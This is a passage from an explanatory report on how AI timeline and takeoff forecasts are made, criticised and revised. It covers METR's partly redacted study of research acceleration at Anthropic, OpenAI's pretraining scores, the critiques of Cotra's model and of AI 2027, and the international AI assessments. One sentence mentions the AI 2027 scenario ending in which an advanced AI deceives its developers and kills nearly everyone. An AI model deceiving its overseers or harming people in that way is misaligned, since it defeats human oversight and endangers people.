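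Employees' impressions are a poor substitute for such an estimate. In informal Slack polls, they said the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their work on average. This is close to Cotra's ten, but METR treated the polls as very loose evidence. In a survey METR (2026) published in May, the typical participant reported working three times as fast with AI but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did in 2021–2025. None of these figures measures how fast models are improving, but a politician who hears "12 times" may easily think that AI itself is improving at that rate.

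### What Anthropic kept back

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens with a notice that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did this because the confidential details could speed up other AI developers. METR had the right to disclose when a redaction mattered to its findings, and it published a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss.

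The missing evidence bears on the most important questions. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the study or see the full version, notes that the reasons for the 80% figure are redacted. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, says the analysis of bottlenecks is redacted too. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports METR's conclusion that no obvious bottleneck would prevent further acceleration over the next year. That conclusion may matter more to forecasters than the present pace, but outsiders cannot check the analysis behind it.

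An earlier episode shows why a company's own summary may not be enough. In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic said AI had significantly sped up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, according to Brinsa, its central estimate was just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated from the private figures that one of the company's leading indicators implied 1.97. The public sentence was defensible, but a reader would not have guessed from it how close the estimate was to two. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but thought the company had plausibly already crossed its early warning threshold.

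METR found weaker work in Anthropic's February report, in which the company relied partly on a small staff survey and counted one missing answer as a "no". METR (2026) accepted the conclusion that the risk was very low, but only because of evidence from elsewhere.

### OpenAI's pretraining record

Two and a half weeks after METR's study, OpenAI published some of the data that outsiders usually have to guess at. *Perplexity and Intelligence*, by its chief scientist (Pachocki, 2026), gives a score for how well OpenAI's models predict text after pretraining, the first and usually largest stage of training. Pachocki acknowledged that this would show competitors where OpenAI stood, but he thought shared safety measures were more urgent.

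The score is the log-perplexity, which Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains with an ordinary sentence. Given the words "I really like", a model assigns some probability to "chocolate" as the next word. OpenAI makes the same calculation for every token in a fixed sample from its own codebase that the models did not train on:

log-perplexity = average of −ln(probability given to the correct next token)

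overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists scores of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a model that started producing groundbreaking results in mathematics. Lower scores are better, and these correspond to typical probabilities of 37%, 40% and 47% for the correct token. Pachocki expected further transformative abilities at scores of around 0.70 to 0.68, or a probability of roughly 50%.

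In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to the data. They found that the score fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since February, seven times as fast. Going from 0.76 to 0.70 takes less than five months at the newer rate and almost three years at the older one. They left OpenAI's latest internal model out of the fit.

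The sevenfold faster fall in this score overstates how much AI progress has sped up, because the score understates progress during the earlier, slower period. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that the score barely moved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, although the later model was far more capable. OpenAI's progress in those years came mostly from later stages of training and from models that reason before they answer, which the score does not capture.

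The measurement may also be at fault. The philosopher Toby Ord suspected that the curve's shape was an artifact. The sample of code is small, and OpenAI changed how it divides text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which can change the score by itself. Neither problem obviously explains a change of slope in February 2026, long after that switch. A more basic problem is that OpenAI plotted the scores against dates rather than against training compute, as Raschka would have liked. Outsiders therefore cannot tell how much of the gain came from better algorithms rather than bigger training runs, and cannot use the record to check METR's 80% figure at a second company.

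Pachocki thought an avalanche of advances in pretraining, like the recent one in mathematics, could "conceivably" come as soon as 2027, but he gave no probability. His own chart is the best public support for that date.

### How the evidence goes round

Companies hold most of the data on how much AI speeds up AI research. METR received data from Anthropic, and METR's estimate was the biggest single reason Lifland and colleagues moved their forecast to 2027. They concluded that companies should pause or slow down, which is also advice to governments. Anthropic cites METR's time horizons as evidence "from the outside world" that AI is improving faster.

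Much of this is ordinary scientific exchange, and each step can add something. METR times people on its own tasks, which gives Anthropic outside evidence, and it has also challenged Anthropic's wording. The danger is that a senator's adviser might collect Anthropic's share filing, METR's study, Cotra's article and the new forecast and conclude that four sources agree, when all four depend largely on what one company measured about itself.

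The same few organizations also appear throughout. Anthropic modelled its original scaling policy on a framework from METR, and METR now judges whether Anthropic has crossed one of its thresholds. Cotra, who built the 2020 timeline model, works at METR. Climate researchers also know each other well, but any of them can download other centres' model results and weight them differently. Nobody outside METR can redo its analysis with the evidence its staff found most convincing.

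Some evidence comes from outside this loop. In April 2026, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* tested several curves on four measures of AI ability, checking how well each curve predicted data not used to fit it. Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration. The main cause it found was reasoning models, which is a different cause from AI doing the research. Public data can show that AI is improving faster, but they are much weaker evidence on whether AI is speeding up its own improvement, which is the evidence a takeoff model needs.

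### Who gains from short timelines

Newton (2026), in *The AI safety vibe shift*, accepts that when AI companies warn about their own products, people can reasonably suspect them of marketing, shifting blame and trying to capture their regulators. A company that says it is about to automate research also tells investors that it may be about to leave its competitors behind. Anthropic's phrase "may imminently meet" appeared in a document for people deciding whether to buy its shares, where it serves as both a warning and a selling point. But US securities law makes companies liable for misleading statements in such filings, so exaggerating there was riskier than in a blog post.

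In 2026, AI company insiders saw the evidence of faster progress before outsiders did. According to Mowshowitz, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times during the year. Anthropic had put the figure at 1.5 or more about six weeks before METR's study. Some insiders also call for measures that would cost their employers money. In September, Amodei called for the industry to slow down and named AI building the next generation of AI as his first concern. That month Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years on pretraining research at Anthropic and OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic in a post that drew 159 million views. *The AI Tipping Point* (Perrigo, 2026) describes growing alarm within the industry.

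A company risks little by calling for a slowdown if it expects nobody to agree to one. ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) contrasts Amodei's appeal with his company's doubled pace of development. Anthropic has a fair excuse for not slowing alone, since it might lose its lead, but this also means it has given up little by making the appeal so far. Coxon's resignation is better evidence of sincerity, though it doesn't make his view of the future more accurate.

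The charge of hype also leaves out companies' incentive to understate how much research is accelerating. Investors may reward a company for saying that research is accelerating, but its own safety policy imposes duties once the acceleration passes a set level. When Anthropic reported on risk in August, its public wording made the acceleration look smaller than its private estimate did. It would therefore be a mistake to assume that every company forecast is too short. It is more useful to ask what the company would have to do, or could sell, if people believed the forecast.

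Anthropic's secrecy is harder to defend than its self-interest. Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for the scaling policy, conceded that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details could show other labs how to go faster. This is a good argument for withholding descriptions of new training methods, even on safety grounds, but a weaker one for withholding results. OpenAI published its scores without explaining how it achieved them, and Anthropic could presumably do something similar. For material that would stay redacted, Mowshowitz endorsed the journalist Kelsey Piper's proposal that Congress subpoena Anthropic, so that legislators could read the full study even if competitors could not.

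## How AI forecasts are checked and revised outside formal review

Outsiders cannot redo METR's study of Anthropic, because the company redacted most of the key evidence. The timeline models are much more open. Cotra published her spreadsheet, the AI Futures Project publishes its code, and outsiders have criticized both in detail. No editor or panel organized this criticism, so whether a mistake is found depends largely on who happens to take an interest.

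### Who does the checking

The author or funder usually picks a forecast's first readers. Open Philanthropy asked Cotra, its own employee, for the biological anchors report. According to Astral Codex Ten's 2022 review, *Biological Anchors*, her main helper was Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who was also her fiancé. Forecasters also read each other's work. When Cotra wrote in November 2026 that AI was dramatically speeding up AI research, she thanked Kokotajlo and Lifland for comments. Four days later, the two men published a forecast that relied heavily on the same METR study. These readers know the subject better than almost anyone, but authors and funders don't have to include a sceptic.

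Publishing a forecast's calculations lets anyone test them without being invited. Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten and later co-wrote *AI 2027*, tested Cotra's spreadsheet for his 2022 review. He assumed faster progress in algorithms, a slower fall in the price of computing, lower spending by companies and different weights on the anchors. The median moved from 2052 to about 2065, and he concluded that his changes made little difference. One of the inputs he changed later turned out to be badly wrong, but his other changes hid the effect of changing it.

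Some forecasters pay for criticism. The AI Futures Project offers bounties for errors in its work and decides which ones qualify. In spring 2025 Kokotajlo and colleagues also bet a sceptic, Diego Basch, $100 that AI would reach their superhuman coder milestone by the end of 2028, with a third person as judge. In 2022 the Future Fund, a grant-maker financed by the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, promised $500,000 for analysis that moved its probabilities about AGI past set limits, and $1.5 million for larger shifts, such as lowering its probability of AGI by 2043 to below 3%. Entrants had to persuade the fund itself. FTX went bankrupt before the contest closed.

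Forecasters also grade themselves. In January 2026 Cotra's median forecast for the leading model's 50% time horizon at the end of the year was 24 hours. Seven weeks later METR already estimated about 12 hours for the newest Claude model, up from about five for its predecessor. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) called her software forecasts much too conservative, though she warned that METR's new estimate was noisy, with a 95% interval from 5 to 66 hours. In February 2026 the AI Futures Project graded *AI 2027*'s predictions for 2025. By August, Lifland and colleagues put real progress at 70–90% of the scenario's pace.

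AI forecasters don't have to answer their critics, who can only publish their comments and hope that others notice. IPCC authors, by contrast, must reply in writing to every comment on their first two drafts.

### What was wrong with biological anchors

Karnofsky acknowledged on his blog, Cold Takes, that many experts had worked on climate modelling for decades, while Cotra's method had little history. He still considered her method the best available way to estimate when transformative AI would arrive.

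In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a February 2026 retrospective on Astral Codex Ten, Alexander judged that Cotra got most of the difficult parts right. She foresaw that AI would improve mainly through more computation, and her assumptions about spending and chip prices were close. He attributed her forecast's late date mostly to one input, the rate at which algorithms improve. Cotra and Davidson had both assumed about 30% a year. Data from Epoch AI, which John Crox used in a 2025 report card on Davidson's model, put the rate at about 200%, which means algorithms tripled in efficiency every year.

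With some smaller errors in the same direction, this meant that effective compute grew 10.7-fold a year, while Cotra and Davidson had expected 3.6-fold. The difference compounds. Getting from GPT-3's training run to the median of Cotra's genome anchor takes a ten-billion-fold increase:

years needed = 10 ÷ log₁₀(growth per year)

The timeline is 18 years at the expected rate and less than 10 at the measured rate. Correcting only the estimate for algorithms shortens it to about 11 years. With Crox's numbers, Davidson's model gives AGI in about 2030 instead of 2043.

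Cotra had based her rate mainly on one paper. It found that the computation needed to match AlexNet, a 2012 image-recognition system, had halved every 16 months, an improvement of about 68% a year. She then assumed slower progress for transformative AI, because researchers can aim directly at a simple benchmark but not at a system nobody has built. She relied on Christiano's summary of the only other study that she knew of. Later research found that the measured rate can vary tenfold with the difficulty of the task, and matching AlexNet was an easy task. Cotra had told readers that she had spent less time on this part of the model than on any of its other main components.

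Critics noticed the weakness in Cotra's estimate of algorithmic progress well before anyone measured the error. In 2022 a blogger who writes as Nostalgebraist pointed out in passing, while making a different objection, how little research supported the estimate. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety group, correctly guessed that algorithms would improve faster than Cotra had assumed. He also thought the model was overconfident because it used single values for such inputs instead of ranges. With ranges, Cotra might have seen how much depended on her estimate of algorithmic progress. Crox's comparison came about five years after the draft, and Alexander's retrospective almost five and a half.

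Within weeks of the retrospective, a reader, David Schneider-Joseph, responded to it by pointing out another possible flaw. To judge how far AI lagged behind the brain in efficiency, Cotra had compared human inventions with their natural counterparts, such as dialysis machines with kidneys and solar panels with leaves. Schneider-Joseph objected that most of these comparisons would have given nearly the same answer 20 years earlier or later, so they contained little information about AI in 2020. Anyone could have made this argument from the 2020 draft, and when Alexander relayed it in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 422*, he asked, "did we all just miss this?"

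Another reader suspected that social pressure had shaped the result, and that if Cotra had used a faster rate of algorithmic progress, she would have adjusted something else to keep a reasonable-sounding date. The reader noted that her 2022 update listed about five reasons for shorter timelines, none of which was simply that algorithms were improving faster. Alexander replied in the Astral Codex Ten comments that she had only one suitable study, and that even rounding its rate up would have left the forecast far too late. His reply is a fair defence of that input but doesn't cover the others, and the suspicion is very hard to test.

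Alexander helped write a competing forecast, so he is not a neutral judge. AGI has not arrived, so he also had to compare Cotra's date with current opinion. The case against her estimate of the rate of algorithmic progress is stronger because it rests on data, though estimates of the true rate still range from threefold to sixfold a year.

### The critique of *AI 2027*'s timeline model

Critics found the errors in *AI 2027* much faster. Within weeks of its publication in April 2025, Peter Johnson complained on Reddit that changing the starting conditions of its timeline model barely affected the forecast, and that the model would predict AGI within a few years even if progress started from almost no capability.

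On 19 June 2025, 11 weeks after AI 2027 was published, *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (titotal, 2025) described a problem with one version of the forecast's model. titotal, a pseudonymous computational physicist, had worked through the code in his spare time. In that version, the first doubling of the time horizon took 4.5 months and each later one took 10% less time than the one before, so the horizon became infinite after 45 months, whether it started at 15 minutes or a billionth of a second. Johnson tried starting the simulation at 15 nanoseconds, about 36 doublings below the real figure. At a constant 4.5 months each, those doublings would have added more than 13 years. In the simulation, which mixed this curve with slower ones, the median arrival date for a superhuman coder moved to 2035, but the most likely date was still the middle of 2026.

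The team had given the accelerating curve a probability of 40–45%. To show how little the data supported any particular shape, titotal fitted two accelerating curves to METR's measurements. Both fit the past data almost equally well, but by 2030 one gave an infinite time horizon and the other a horizon of a few months. He also found that a graph Alexander and Kokotajlo shared alongside new results did not come from the model.

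Running the model backwards exposed its costliest mistake. It implied that AI research in 2022 went at only about 0.6 times its normal speed, as if AI tools had been getting in the way, while the forecasters believed the tools had helped slightly. In its later reply, the team traced this to a programming error. The code filled in the growth of AI's help between today's speed-up, 1.1, and the 8.5 expected from a superhuman coder. Lifland had meant to do this only for the part above 1, the actual benefit. Halfway through, the two methods give:

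- as programmed: √(1.1 × 8.5) ≈ 3.1
- as intended: 1 + √(0.1 × 7.5) ≈ 1.9

The model had therefore greatly overestimated how helpful AI would be early on. Correcting this error alone moved the median date for a superhuman coder nine months later.

More than 100 people commented on *AI 2027* before it came out, but none of them found this. Most had read the story. The team later said that it had also sent them the write-up of the timeline model, but that almost none of them looked at it. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of AI hype, said he had read "a little piece" in draft, although the team had sent him the whole website. Forecasters at the company FutureSearch did work on the model, but mainly to estimate its inputs. They published their disagreements in *Where the AI 2027 Report Gets It Wrong on Superintelligence Timelines*, including a lower probability that superhuman coders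 would arrive soon.

Most critics examined the timeline forecast and paid less attention to the takeoff forecast, which the team considered more important. The takeoff forecast has AI doing roughly a century's worth of research in about a year. The entrepreneur Steve Newman objected that a process can go only as fast as its slowest part allows. If 2% of the work cannot go any faster, the whole process can speed up at most 50-fold, and the century of research takes at least two years. The team endorsed a reply by Ryan Greenblatt, who argued that an AI better than the best researchers would leave no work that only people could do. He argued that the important bottleneck would then be computing power for experiments. He thought better judgement about which experiments to run might get around much of it, but nobody had evidence in 2025 to settle the disagreement.

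### How the authors answered

Lifland had read titotal's critique for factual errors before it was published, and he replied publicly within five hours. He acknowledged several mistakes and announced a $500 bounty for titotal. He first said that the criticisms would not move the team's overall median significantly, but later edited the comment to say that they plausibly would. Titotal also withdrew a mistaken charge that the write-up had left out an input. In *Analyzing A Critique Of The AI 2027 Timeline Forecasts*, Mowshowitz praised the exchange as the way criticism should work.

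The AI Futures Project published its full reply, *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*, in late 2025. It reported that after it fixed the problems titotal and Johnson had raised, and a few it had found itself, the median date for a superhuman coder in one of its two models moved from August 2027 to November 2029. The probability of one by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%. The project also paid Johnson $500.

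On the website, they removed one argument for the accelerating curve, explained that the disputed graph showed a simplified trend, and added that the forecast "relies substantially on intuitive judgment". While working on the graph, they found another programming error, which titotal had missed and which had made near-term progress look too fast.

The forecasters kept the accelerating curve and now thought they should have given it a probability above 45%, partly because an AI better than people at everything would have an infinite time horizon. But that argument doesn't show that the acceleration has already started, or that each doubling of the time horizon takes 10% less time than the one before.

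The two sides also disagreed about whether such a model was worth publishing. In titotal's view, people should not base important decisions on a model unless it has strong theoretical support or a good record against data. The authors answered that the alternative was guesswork, since someone deciding whether to go to law school, for example, has to assume something about when AGI will arrive, even if they never put a number on it. One commenter replied that a bad model can be worse than none, citing a well-known economics paper on government debt that politicians had used to justify austerity before others found a spreadsheet error in it.

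Both sides recommended plans that would work under very different timelines, so the dispute matters much less to a reader who uses the forecast as one scenario among several than to one who remembers only the year.

### The revisions in order

| Date | Milestone | Definition | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | AGI | None in the note that explains the date | 2027 as the most likely year, with later medians |
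| April 2025 | Superhuman coder | Does any coding task the best engineer at the leading company does, much faster and more cheaply | March 2027 in the scenario; medians of 2028 (Kokotajlo) and 2030 (Lifland) |
| June 2025 | Superhuman coder | Same | Medians of 2029 and 2030 in Lifland's two revised models |
| December 2025 | Automated Coder | The leading company would rather dismiss its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding | Early 2030s with Lifland's inputs |
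| August 2026 | Automated Coder | Same | Medians of November 2027 (Kokotajlo), January 2029 (Halstead) and January 2030 (Lifland) |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | A company would rather rely wholly on AI researchers than on the best human team working without AI | 50% before 2029 (Kokotajlo) |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Same | Likely in 2027 (all the authors) |

The dates in the headlines, which went from 2027 to the early 2030s and back, were forecasts of different things. The first was the most likely year for AGI, the second a median for automated coding, and the third a forecast for automated research. Lifland's dates for coding went from 2030 to the early 2030s and then to January 2030, on slightly different definitions. The forecasts for a superhuman AI researcher did change on a single definition. In less than three months, Kokotajlo's median moved from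 the end of 2028 to some point in 2027. Lifland's moved further, since in August even his median for automated coding had been January 2030.

The reason was a result to which their model had assigned a very low probability. Lifland and colleagues inferred from METR's study that AI was making overall progress at Anthropic 1.7 times as fast as it would be without AI. Kokotajlo's August version, the most aggressive of the three, gave less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November. This does not prove the model wrong, since unlikely things happen and METR's range was wide. At the bottom of that range, the speed-up would be only about 1.2 times, which would have been much less surprising.

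The team nevertheless treated it as a failure of the model. They kept only the simulated futures that matched the new estimate, which gave a median of February 2027 for a superhuman AI researcher. That date comes from combinations of inputs they had thought improbable in August. When they also required a speed-up of 1.2 times in May 2026, the date moved later. Simpler extrapolations gave dates from mid-2027 to mid-2028. They listed possible reasons for the model's mistake but changed the forecast without reaching a strong conclusion about the cause.

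### How people heard the revisions

After the December 2025 model came out, *The Guardian* ran the headline "Leading AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity", and other newspapers published similar reports. In January 2026, the AI Futures Project wrote in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* that the coverage contained substantial errors. Reporters had compared the old most likely year with a new median, which exaggerated the delay, and had presented results based on Lifland's inputs as Kokotajlo's view. The project accepted part of the blame because it had not prominently displayed its old medians or its new most likely year. It also made Kokotajlo's inputs the default on its website.

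Careful readers made similar mistakes. Mowshowitz wrote in 2025 that Kokotajlo had moved his median forecast to 2028 because of events since *AI 2027* was published, but according to the AI Futures Project, his median was already 2028 at publication.

Sriram Krishnan, the White House adviser, objected that the title "AI 2027" hid the probabilities. Kokotajlo answered that 2027 had been his most likely year and that the first footnote gave his later median. His median had been 2027 when the team began the story and moved to 2028 before they finished. They considered setting every event a year later, but decided this would take a lot of work without changing the implications. He said he had not expected people to make so much of the difference.

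Krishnan had the better argument about the title. Far more people see a title than a footnote, and officials who remembered "2027" had no reason to suspect that the authors thought a later date was more likely than not. The November update weakens any suggestion that 2027 was a foolish choice, but its title, "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All", repeats the problem. In the text, the authors give only a 35–65% chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028.

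Marcus called the scenario fiction that its authors had postponed. They have since returned to 2027 and think that AI is speeding up research about five months ahead of the scenario. But changing their own forecast doesn't show that the scenario is realistic. METR's measurements are better evidence, but they cover only the pace of progress, not whether an advanced AI would deceive its developers and later kill nearly everyone, as it does in one of the endings. The scenario predicts a superhuman coder in March 2027, so that part can soon be checked.

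### Compared with formal review

Informal review is much faster than formal review. The critique of *AI 2027* took 11 weeks, and the first reply took an afternoon. In November 2026 the team published a new forecast five days after METR's study. Open code also lets critics run a model themselves, a check that journal referees often skip. The timeline model was only about 300 lines long, and titotal found the strange result for 2022 by running it. A referee who had read only the write-up would probably have missed that result.

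However, the speed depended on Lifland's willingness to engage, a critic with enough spare time, and the scenario having gone viral. When people questioned Cotra's rate of algorithmic progress in 2022, nobody had to answer them, and Crox didn't compare that rate with the data until three years later.

Nobody was responsible for comparing the models. Cotra and Davidson used nearly the same rate, so their agreement could have looked like confirmation. An assessment panel would have had reason to ask where both numbers came from, and might have found how little evidence supported them. FutureSearch and *AI 2027* gave different probabilities for the same milestone on different websites, and readers had to reconcile them themselves.

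Corrections also don't reliably reach the people who used the old figure. In May 2025, JD Vance said he had read *AI 2027*. This was a month before titotal's critique and six months before *AI 2027* was updated with a note about the most likely year. Vance would have had to return to the website to see the correction. Kokotajlo gave the Senate his 50% estimate for the end of 2028 on the record. He replaced it on a blog six weeks later, and no rule required him to tell the senators. The IPCC, by contrast, has a written procedure for correcting finished reports, and governments know where to look for corrections.

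## International AI assessments and the case for reviewing forecasts

Nobody has the job of telling governments when an AI forecast has changed, but governments can get international assessments of AI research from three sources: the *International AI Safety Report*, the UN's scientific panel on AI, and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich democracies. In 2026, all three covered how fast AI might improve and took seriously the idea that AI could speed up its own development. None of them compared the timeline models with one another, the way the IPCC compared climate models.

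### The International AI Safety Report

Governments commissioned the International AI Safety Report at the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023. Yoshua Bengio has chaired it since the interim version, which the UK government published as the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*. Full editions followed in January 2025 and February 2026. In the first, he and his co-authors wrote that some experts expected slow progress, others rapid or extremely rapid progress, but they did not estimate how likely each was. They finished writing in early December 2024. Later that month, OpenAI announced strong test results for a model called o3, and Bengio added a note saying that progress might stay fast or even accelerate. In October 2025, the team began publishing shorter updates between editions, starting with one on capabilities.

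The second edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), has a section on AI capabilities by 2030. It found that progress could plausibly stall, slow down, continue at its recent rate or accelerate dramatically, with "little expert consensus" on which was most likely.

The section gives no date for AGI. The closest it comes to one is an extrapolation of METR's time-horizon trend. AI could complete software tasks that take people about 30 minutes with an 80% success rate, and the length of tasks it could complete at that rate was doubling roughly every seven months. If the trend continued, AI would complete projects that take people several hours by 2027–2028 and several days by the end of the decade. Bengio and colleagues warned that many professions need more than 80% reliability, and that METR's tasks leave out many of the complications of real work,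 such as incomplete information.

On takeoff, they relied on a pilot study in which METR asked forecasters whether the progress made from 2018 to 2024 might soon be compressed from six years into two, which would triple the pace. AI forecasting specialists gave this a median probability of 20%, and superforecasters gave it 8%. The superforecasters' estimate rose to 18% if they assumed that AI would outperform people on month-long research projects. In November 2026, METR estimated the speed-up at Anthropic to be about twofold, though from a more recent baseline.

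The section cites neither *AI 2027* nor Cotra's 2020 report, although Davidson helped write the international assessment and Lifland informally reviewed it. It does cite a paper Davidson co-wrote on whether automated research could cause an "intelligence explosion", and an Epoch AI essay arguing for AI timelines of several decades. Bengio and colleagues did not test one argument against the other. A minister can learn from the section why experts disagree, for example about energy, data and the automation of research, but not how much each disagreement would change a forecast date.

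They used words such as "likely" and "plausible" in their everyday sense. When they wrote that energy shortages would "likely not" stop the growth of computing before 2030, a reader could not tell whether they meant a probability of 60% or 95%.

More than 100 experts contributed to the report, but some of its figures are hard to reconcile. The summary at the head of the section projects that the compute used for the largest training runs could grow 125-fold by 2030, while the main text gives roughly 3,000-fold. Fivefold growth a year produces the first figure after three years and the second after five, so they probably assume different starting points. Bengio and colleagues also wrote that if algorithms kept improving at the upper end of current estimates, developers would need 10 to 100 times less compute by 2030 for the same capabilities. The upper end they cited is sixfold a year:

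saving over four years = 6⁴ ≈ 1,300 times

A saving of 10 to 100 times over four years is an improvement of only about 1.8- to 3.2-fold a year. The difference matters to anyone setting a compute threshold. Having many reviewers did not ensure that somebody checked the arithmetic, just as having many readers did not ensure it for *AI 2027*.

### The UN panel

The UN General Assembly set up the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025, after negotiations between governments, according to Onmanorama (2026). Its 40 members serve in a personal capacity, and the United Nations (2026) expects their first comprehensive report in 2027. The Standard's *UN report sees enormous potential benefits and big risks from AI* gives their term as three years. The panel's two chairs are Bengio and Maria Ressa, a journalist from the Philippines.

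The panel released its first findings on 1 July 2026, in the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026). Its members described their expectations for the short, medium and long term but gave no years or probabilities. They expected early AI agents that handle real tasks in the short term, and networks of agents and AI that can reason about causes in the medium term. For the long term they listed "self-improving agents" and "exponential acceleration of the technology", which together describe a takeoff. Without dates, an official could read the list as a forecast for the next five years or the next fifty.

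The panel gave more exact figures for recent trends. It reproduced an analysis by Epoch AI in which METR's time horizon had doubled every 4.6 months since October 2024, compared with every 6.6 months before. If AI could reliably complete 30-minute tasks at the start of 2026, doubling every seven months, as in the *International AI Safety Report*, would bring it to tasks of about 58 hours, or seven working days, four years later. Doubling every 4.6 months would bring it to about 690 hours, or four working months. The two reports came out five months apart, and Bengio chaired or co-chaired the work on both, but neither report compares these projections.

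In its main statement about the near future, the panel said that AI agents would soon complete tasks that take programmers days or weeks "if this rate of improvement continues". UN News' *‘The science is here’* listed this statement among the panel's warnings but left out the condition. Timeline claims had already been restated with more certainty at the House hearing and in von der Leyen's speech, but in this case both publications came from the UN.

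### The OECD's four trajectories

*Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026), written by OECD staff, is the most detailed of the three treatments. It reviews research available up to October 2025, draws on interviews with nine experts and describes four scenarios. Bengio and colleagues used shortened versions of these scenarios in their report.

Each scenario has a rule for how the length of tasks AI can do will change. Applying these rules to GPT-5, which could complete 26-minute software tasks with 80% reliability in August 2025, gives roughly the following results.

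| Scenario | Rule | Task length in mid-2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Progress stalls | Length levels off at twice its 2025 value | 50 minutes |
| Progress slows | Each doubling takes 30% longer than the one before | 12 hours |
| Progress continues | Each doubling takes seven months | 135 hours, or over three working weeks |
| Progress accelerates | Each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before | More than 20 working years |

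For the fastest scenario, Hobbs and colleagues gave only "more than a month". This is sensible because nobody knows what a 20-year software task would be. They described AI in that scenario as matching or surpassing people at cognitive tasks, and also considered a variant that ends in superintelligence.

The date of the fastest scenario depends heavily on the 10%, which they called "relatively arbitrary". In their calculation, AI reaches the same level in 2027 if each doubling is 30% quicker than the last, in 2034 if it is 3% quicker, and in 2037 if the pace stays constant. With a speed-up of 30%, all future doublings together take little more than 23 months:

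7 + 7 × 0.7 + 7 × 0.7² + … = 7 ÷ 0.3 ≈ 23 months

One uncertain input therefore moves the date by ten years. The timeline model behind *AI 2027* used the same 10%, and critics attacked that choice in 2025. An official who noticed that both documents assumed the same acceleration might take this as confirmation, although neither measured it.

Hobbs and colleagues assigned no probabilities to the scenarios because they thought the uncertainty was too great. When they asked the nine experts what they expected by 2030, the answers matched the two middle scenarios, but all nine considered a wide range plausible. Readers could miss this useful finding because the main conclusion is that the evidence cannot rule out any of the four scenarios. The OECD presents *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* as "a baseline for analysing future developments", but a finance ministry cannot use a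 baseline that runs from a plateau to superintelligence to decide how much to spend on preparing for either. GO-Science's *AI Scenarios 2030*, an update of the British government's scenarios, has the same limitation. GO-Science offers it as a shared starting point for officials and stresses that the scenarios are "not predictions".

### How the three compare with the IPCC

| | IPCC | International AI Safety Report | UN panel | OECD paper |
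|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mandate | Assess climate research for governments | Bring together evidence on general-purpose AI and its emerging risks | Assess AI's opportunities, risks and impacts outside the military domain | Help governments plan for AI progress to 2030 |
| Choice of authors | Governments and observers nominate, elected scientists choose | The chair leads an independent team of over 30 writers | The General Assembly appoints 40 experts whom the Secretary-General proposes | OECD staff |
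| Review | Authors answer every comment on two drafts | Outside experts, government nominees, companies and civil society comment, and writers decide what to use | Members reach broad agreement, but none has to endorse every point | An OECD expert group and national delegates comment |
| Government approval | Line by line for the summary | None | None | None |
| Uncertainty language | Fixed probability scale and grades of confidence | Everyday words, with some numbers from other studies | Everyday words | Scenarios without probabilities |
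| Frequency | Every five to seven years | About yearly, with shorter updates | Yearly, with briefs on particular topics | Once so far |

The three AI efforts also overlap more than the table suggests. Seven of the nine experts the OECD interviewed also serve on the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio as chair and the other six as senior advisers. Two more of the report's senior advisers, whom the OECD did not interview, sit with Bengio on the UN panel, which cites the report repeatedly. This overlap makes agreement among the three efforts weaker evidence than it looks, though it is not improper, since a small field has few people with the right knowledge.

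Governments have less control over the wording of AI assessments than over that of an IPCC summary. More than 30 countries and international organizations nominated advisers for the *International AI Safety Report*, but the advisers gave only technical feedback, and the writers had full control of the text. The UN panel likewise decided what to include. The reports therefore avoid the bargaining of an approval session, but any government can say that it never agreed to the text.

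### What a review could add

The UN panel has already compared forecasts in one field, economics. It compared estimates that AI would add less than 1% to productivity over ten years with projections that the economy would be 5–7% larger. It also described a scenario of full automation in which output rises tenfold while wages fall sharply, and it reported a large survey of economists. Their median forecast was productivity growth of about 1.2% a year by 2030, or up to 2% if AI advanced rapidly.

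The survey also found that most of the disagreement among experts remained when they were asked to assume the same rate of AI progress. They disagreed mainly about how the economy would absorb AI. This is useful to a minister because it means even a perfect forecast of AI capabilities would leave most of the economic question open.

Nobody has done the same for timeline forecasts. Lifland and Kokotajlo used the same model in August 2026, but their medians for automated coding were more than two years apart. A reviewer could set each input in turn to the same value in both forecasts and see how much the gap shrinks. If most of the gap came from different estimates of how much AI speeds up programmers today, a government could pay for a better measurement. If it came from different intuitions about what the model leaves out, more data would not help much, and the government would have to plan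 for both dates.

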